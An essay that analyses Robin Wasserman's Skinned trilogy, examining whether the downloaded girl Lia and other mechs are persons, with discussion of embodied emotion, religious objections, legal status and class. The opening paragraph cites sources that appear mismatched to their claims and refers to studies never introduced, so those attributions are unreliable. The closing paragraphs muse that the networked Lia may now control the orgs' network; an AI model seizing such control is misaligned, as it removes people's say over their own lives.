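Researchers still disagree about whether losing bodily sensation through spinal injury dulls emotion. Pecchinenda, Gonzalez Pizzio and colleagues (2022), in *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution*, write that several studies show a marked reduction in emotional experience. Part of their evidence is a 1970s experiment in which men with high spinal injuries reported less arousal at sexual slides than men with lower ones. Bermond and colleagues had already objected that all the men with neck injuries were living in a hospital, while most of the others answered at home. According to Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, a newer comparison with healthy people found that patients with complete injuries had trouble judging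 their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes but recognised emotions in faces normally. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* (2021) describes the human results as mixed.

The evidence suggests fairly strongly that people don't need the full range of bodily signals to have strong emotions. It is compatible with the weaker idea that the body makes some emotions feel more intense, which is closer to what Wasserman shows. Lia is furious, disgusted and grief-stricken through much of the trilogy, and complains that nothing feels real. The novels' portrayal is best supported on sex, where Hohmann found the most consistent loss. The Dutch study didn't measure sexual feeling, so its results can't contradict his on that point.

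No patient has lost exactly what Lia has. People with spinal cord injuries keep their hormones and the vagus nerve, which connects many internal organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. Lia has no organs, but she can run, dance and feel a hand on her shoulder.

### Is Lia operating a machine?

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction compares Lia to the operator of a giant robot, and the comparison fits her dancing in *Wired*. She sends "silent commands" from her brain to her limbs, and she has practised in front of a mirror until her movements look smooth. Before the crash, she could forget herself while running and be aware only of her breath and muscles. Dancing used to have a similar effect, but now she has to supervise every move.

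A person can lose this ease without becoming a pilot. Ian Waterman, an Englishman, lost all touch and sense of position below the neck after an illness at nineteen, and taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and planning each action, but he was still moving his own body. A pilot also has another body to return to when the robot is damaged. Lia has none, and she feels the pain in *Skinned* herself rather than observing it from a distance. The pilot comparison suits her first weeks better than her later life, since Kirkus Reviews wrote in 2010 that by *Wired* she is "even more comfortable in the bionic body".

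Other readers have seen Lia's body as a metaphor for adolescence, when your own body can seem like a stranger's. Wasserman agreed that there were physical parallels, but said that for her the story was about Lia's struggle to accept that her life had changed overnight and would never change back. She connected that struggle with her own shock when she first realised that bad things don't only happen to other people, and with the loneliness of being a teenager nobody looked at closely enough to know.

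Her answer separates Lia's mind from her body more sharply than her own premise allows, since part of what Lia can't accept is how the new body feels. But she is right that the parallel with adolescence is limited, because teenagers usually get used to their new bodies as they grow up, and Lia's body will never mature.

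## Whether mechs are persons, and who gets to decide

*Skinned* has an epigraph by an anonymous writer of 1744, which Loewe Verlag includes in its German sample. The writer asks you to imagine that you have only ever seen mountains of lead, blocks of marble and stones. Someone then shows you a repeating watch and little automata that talk, sing, play the flute, eat and drink. The writer asks whether, before you had examined the springs that move them, you wouldn't be tempted to believe that they had souls, as you do.

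The writer seems to expect that people will stop being tempted to think a machine has a mind once they find the springs inside it. That may be right for a clockwork flautist, but it works less well for a mech. Lia's head contains a computer, but no soul is visible among the signalling cells in a human head either, so looking inside only helps if you already know which mechanisms can have a mind.

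A person in the moral sense has moral claims of its own, so that hurting it wrongs it and not just its owner, while a person in the legal sense has rights that the law recognises. John Locke, in the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694), defined a person as a thinking being that can reflect and consider itself as the same self at different times. He distinguished this from being a human animal. The narrator of *Skinned* meets Locke's definition on the first page, whether or not she is Lia Kahn, but the other characters can't read her narration and must judge her from the outside.

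### Zo and Savona

Zo thinks her sister Lia died and a machine came home under Lia's name, and nothing the mech remembers can prove Zo wrong. She takes over Lia's friends and boyfriend partly to keep her sister's life away from the impostor. Even their father says at one point that he wishes he hadn't had Lia downloaded.

But Zo's view is about whether the mech is Lia, and it does little to show that the mech is not a person. If the mech is pretending to be Lia, then it has a mind that can pretend, and Zo might be wronging it. The sisters have reconciled by the end of *Wired*, and a reader on Goodreads writes that Zo has forgiven Lia and accepted who she is. Zo could do that without settling whether the mech is the same girl who got into the car.

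Rai Savona objects to mechs on religious grounds. Cassady writes that Savona's Brotherhood of Man considers them against God's will. A believer could argue that human life is sacred because only God can give it, so a company can't manufacture it. On this view, BioMax can copy whatever a scanner records about a brain, but a scanner doesn't record souls, so a mech is only a likeness of the person.

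Alan Turing answered a similar objection to thinking machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He argued that the objection limits God's power, since God could presumably give a machine a soul. He added that building such machines would no more usurp God's role than having children does. Savona also cannot detect the souls of orgs. He assumes that orgs have souls but refuses to assume the same of mechs.

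According to PaperBackSwap, Savona wants to force BioMax to stop making mechs and to limit the lives of those that already exist. The first demand would make sense even if mechs were persons, because you can oppose a way of making people without thinking that the people made that way don't matter. The second is much harder to justify. Cassady notes that the Brotherhood is willing to kill innocent people to prevent more downloads, which conflicts with defending the sanctity of life.

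Wasserman returns to the religious question in the epigraphs to *Wired*, which Loewe Verlag prints in German. In one, Wordsworth describes a London fair and groups clockwork and waxworks with freaks of nature as a "parliament of monsters". In the other, the German writer Jean Paul says that human beings are the angels' machines. If he were right, humans would have makers too, so having a maker could hardly rule out having a soul.

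### Auden's change of mind

Auden accepts Lia when almost nobody else does. He jumps into the waterfall because he forgets that she is nearly indestructible, so he must have thought of her as a girl who could die. After he is injured, he blames her. In *Wired*, Lia says that he and his followers blame every skinner for what was her fault.

Auden could become hostile to mechs and still believe they have minds. He could argue that orgs and mechs can't safely share a life, because a mech can walk away from a fall that cripples an org. The mechs on Quinn's estate do dangerous things for fun, and an org friend who joined them would probably get hurt. That is a good reason for an org to be careful, and perhaps for Auden to avoid Lia. But it is no reason to blame mechs he has never met, and Lia didn't need or want him to jump.

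A reader of *Crashed* on Goodreads points out that the mechs' opponents have different motives. Some are angry and want somebody to be angry at, some sincerely think they are right, and some hide behind religion. Auden seems to have started in the first group.

### The same people, or something new

In her speeches for BioMax, Lia says that mechs are the same people they were before the download. If that is true, the download is a medical treatment, and nobody loses their rights by having one. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to invent a new category of person.

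The weakness of basing mechs' claims entirely on personal identity is that an org who becomes convinced that the original Lia died can conclude that the mech has no claim to anything. It also encourages mechs to hide whatever makes them different. Lia gave up her added abilities to live with her parents again, though those abilities weren't hurting anyone.

Jude thinks mechs should stop imitating orgs. He has silver hair and orange eyes, and wears transparent skin on one arm to show the circuits. His view has an advantage over Lia's because it doesn't matter to him whether the org Jude survived. Even a new being has moral claims from the day it wakes up if it can think and suffer.

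Jude goes from saying that mechs are different to wanting a world without orgs. At an underwater party in the chapter on Barnes & Noble's website, Lia imagines the glass dome cracking and the guests drowning, then recognises the fantasy as Jude's. He would have called such a world "purified". Being a new kind of person doesn't justify wanting orgs gone, and if mechs have claims because they have minds, orgs have the same claims. Lia also notices that what Jude calls good for the mechs is very often good for Jude himself.

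### Where the line falls

When Lia's coach drops her from the team, she argues that other runners have robotic body parts and nobody excludes them. The coach could reasonably reply that a runner who never gets tired makes the race unfair. That would be a reason to keep mechs out of races, but not out of schools or families.

Lia's friends are also partly manufactured. In the sample of *Skinned*, Lia says her parents chose girls with blond hair and blue eyes, and paid extra for a low body mass index and a reasonably high IQ. Orgs who have had their own children designed can't very well object to Lia for being designed. Auden, whose mother refused to "play God" in this way, has artificial limbs himself by the time he leads a campaign against artificial people.

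These cases show that someone in Lia's world can have artificial parts or a designed body and still count as human. They don't settle whether Lia does, though, because the runners and Auden still have the brains they were born with. An org can consistently count them as human and exclude Lia because she no longer has hers.

He then has to explain why the brain matters so much. If the obvious answer is right, and it matters because people think and feel with it, then anything else that lets someone think and feel ought to matter too, and the org is back to asking whether Lia does. He could insist that only living tissue can think and feel, but nobody in the trilogy has shown this, and readers have three volumes of Lia's thoughts as evidence against it.

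### From the estate to the temple

In *Crashed* the mechs live apart from orgs, on what Kirkus Reviews (2009) calls a "protected compound". According to PaperBackSwap, Lia gives tours of it to newly downloaded mechs who are thinking of moving in. Jude supplies the residents with bootleg technology, including "dreamers", which a German reader on Goodreads describes as a sort of drug that overloads a mech's system to make it feel something.

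Jude sends Lia and Riley to a corp town to meet his supplier, and somebody releases a poison gas while they are there. In her Goodreads review, the fantasy novelist Tamora Pierce says that the gas kills more than thirty people and that a camera records the attacker, who has Lia's face. The gas doesn't harm Lia or Riley, and they run because they expect orgs to blame them. Such a recording would be fairly good evidence against an org, but it is weaker evidence against a mech, because the factory that made her face could presumably make another.

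The attack helps Savona, who can now cite the deaths it caused. The Brotherhood kidnaps mechs and ties them to poles at the altar of its temple, and it is rumoured to be looking for a way to kill mechs permanently. Ani, hurt by Quinn's affairs, turns on her friends. Jude responds by trying to blow up the laboratory at the edge of the temple complex with the orgs still inside. Lia helps him before she stops him, so she can't claim that mechs are harmless. The explosion still destroys the building and burns Riley.

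BioMax then publishes a false account, in which Brotherhood fanatics nearly killed a building full of their own people and a few innocent mechs. Lia knows that the mechs nearly killed the orgs, but she keeps quiet because the truth would be "counterproductive". It would confirm what Savona has been saying about mechs and be very bad for BioMax, which makes them.

Savona goes into hiding, and some people think he died in the explosion. Later he surrenders at BioMax. Corporate security pardons him, he announces that he regrets how he treated the mechs, and he returns to the Brotherhood as an unofficial adviser to Auden. Lia thinks BioMax let him off because he was more useful as a saviour than as a martyr. The company forgave him for what he did to the mechs, and Lia had to recite a script on television approving of it.

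A Goodreads reviewer of *Wired* writes that the Brotherhood's new tolerance is an act. BioMax's tolerance is not much better, since the company tolerates whoever is useful.

### Fifteen days on show

BioMax's public relations director, Kiri Napoor, persuades Lia to appear in the vidlife, which is meant to convince orgs that mechs have feelings by making them care about Lia's fights and love affairs. Lia sums up her job as "Just make them love you."

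A voice in Lia's head passes on the audience's orders. It has her tell two women, falsely, that a third has slept with the man they are fighting over. Lia doesn't know why she is lying, because the audience hasn't decided yet. She usually makes up the words herself, which she calls "a miniature measure of freedom".

This is a terrible argument that mechs are persons. One reason to think someone is a person is that she has her own purposes and can refuse other people's. But Lia shows the public a machine that does what it is told. At the start of *Wired*, she explains that she is obeying the voice "because machines follow orders, and I am a machine."

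Some people at BioMax can't see how playing a part will convince anyone of anything about the real Lia. She thinks this is because they don't watch vidlifes, whose viewers know the performers are acting but believe in them more the longer they watch. She may well be right about viewers. But then the campaign, like the automata in the epigraph, tempts people to see a lifelike performance and believe in a soul. They would have believed just as readily if Lia had been an empty machine with a good script.

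The vidlife helps the mechs' case, probably by accident, by showing that Lia's obedience doesn't prove she isn't a person. The other performers are orgs, and they obey their voices too. One of them, Pria, has been doing it for two years without a day off. Lia wonders whether Pria still knows the difference between the show and her life, but nobody thinks Pria has stopped being a person. Still, Lia's obedience isn't evidence that she is a person.

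The campaign also makes the mechs' safety depend on their popularity. The audience enjoys fights, "especially when the skinner lost", and away from the cameras people beat up mechs who try to get into org-only clubs. When an interviewer says "skinners" on air and Lia tells her the word is derogatory, Kiri raises a hand to warn Lia off, because Lia is allowed to be charming but not to ask for anything.

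On Lia's last night on the show, Jude kisses her and she slaps him. She has just remembered that "sometimes the puppet could pull her own strings". The slap is one of the few things she does on the show without an order, but it probably looks like the rest of her performance to the viewers, who she knows like a fight.

### What the law recognises

Wasserman told Reactor that in *Crashed* the mechs demand their rights from a hostile world. Lia appears before legislative committees in *Wired*, which suggests that lawmakers are still undecided. In the publisher's summary on Margins' *Cold Awakening*, she is trying to convince the world that mechs "deserve to exist", which people don't usually have to argue if their legal position is secure.

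Some details suggest that mechs are legal persons for certain purposes. Quinn has almost unlimited credit and lets the others live on her estate, so somebody must recognise her as its owner. Jude is a fugitive accused of attempted bombing, so his accusers are treating him as responsible for his actions, not as a faulty machine. It is less clear how they reconcile this with BioMax's story that the Brotherhood was to blame.

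The law seems much better at holding mechs responsible than at protecting them. Savona's followers kidnapped mechs and hung them up in a temple, and a company's security department pardoned him. Pierce notes that BioMax also holds the patents on the mechs. Even a mech with full legal rights would need BioMax's bodies and backups to stay alive. Lia says "call-me-Ben", the employee who repairs her, has the power of life and death over her.

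### Who gets a download

Lia's family was rich enough to save her with a treatment that BioMax had tested on poor volunteers from the city, including Jude and Riley. The German reader on Goodreads, who was horrified by what happened to the first of them, puts "volunteers" in quotation marks. Agreeing to let somebody slice up your brain because you are poor is weak consent.

Onion argues that orgs resent mechs partly because mechs have bought immortality through what amounts to better health care. She thinks the trilogy makes explicit a connection between physical power and social class that *Twilight* only hints at. This helps explain some of the Brotherhood's appeal. The Brotherhood feeds the hungry, and its members can see that people like Lia get another life while people like them don't. Their complaint about who can get a download is a good one, but it doesn't show that mechs aren't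 persons. Not all mechs were rich, either, since Jude and Riley never had any money.

Money isn't the only barrier to a download. Auden goes to school with Lia, but BioMax won't download him after the waterfall because there is mental illness in his family. If Lia is right that a download saves the patient's life, BioMax is refusing to save people because of their relatives' medical history. Auden therefore has a grievance against BioMax as well as Lia, and he takes it out on the mechs, although they didn't make the rule.

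Lia grows up with her father's idea that people have to earn their value, long before anyone questions hers. He keeps her first-place running trophies in his office and lets her have the second-place ones, and the rest go in the rubbish. He also likes to quote "Arbeit macht frei", the slogan the Nazis put over the gates of concentration camps. When Lia repeats it at school at twelve, a teacher slaps her and tells her where it comes from. Her father has the teacher fired and says a hundred years is long enough to be sensitive about anything.

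Riley was black before the download, and BioMax put him in a generic white body. One Goodreads reader sees this as the work of a company that would build white robots before any other kind, while another sees a future in which everyone has to look the same. When Riley gets a body that looks more like his old one at the end of *Crashed*, Lia recoils from it at first. The second reader credits her for being honest about this and for later accepting him. But she should know better, because she watched her own boyfriend flinch when he touched her new body.

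In *Wired*, Riley's change of body gives him back his old appearance, but Onion points out that the novel's cover doesn't seem to reflect this.

### BioMax's plan and Lia's decision

In *Wired*, Jude brings Lia evidence that BioMax is using the download technology for what the publisher's summary calls "a great evil". Kirkus Reviews calls the plan "insidious and deadly". Neither describes the plan, but a Goodreads reader writes that Lia and her friends have to act before BioMax and the Brotherhood silence all the mechs.

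The backups give BioMax a power that nobody has over an org. It could delete a mech's stored mind, or wake the copy without anyone outside the company knowing that there was another person there. Even a mech's friends may not be able to tell whether he is dead. Most readers say Riley is erased in this volume, but one writes that his friends later find out he was somehow still alive.

The mechs have very little to bargain with. One reader complains that Lia and her friends have no leverage when they confront BioMax, and says it's unclear what they hoped to achieve. Another says the whole conspiracy amounts to one person doing one bad thing in one place.

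Lia's answer is to upload herself to the network and give up her body, a decision she can never reverse. She says she has become one with everything and understands what she has to do next. Readers disagree about what she has become. One calls her a computer virus. Another thinks her thoughts and memories are now in every intelligent machine, including fridges and toasters, and finds it ironic that Lia spent so long trying not to be seen as a toaster and ended up as one. A third found the ending "both exultant and poignant".

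Now that Lia's mind is spread across a whole network, her speeches for BioMax wouldn't help her. She can't tell orgs that she is exactly like them, and she has no face to win their love. She has gone further than Jude, who wanted mechs to stop imitating humans but still kept a human shape. If she is still a person, it can only be because a being who thinks and cares about what happens is still there, and it isn't obvious that a networked mind would be one such being rather than many, or none.

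Lia may also have become very powerful, since the orgs keep so much of their lives on the network. For most of the trilogy, they had been deciding what to do about her. If she really controls the network, she now has that power over them, and they have as little say as she had when BioMax pardoned Savona.
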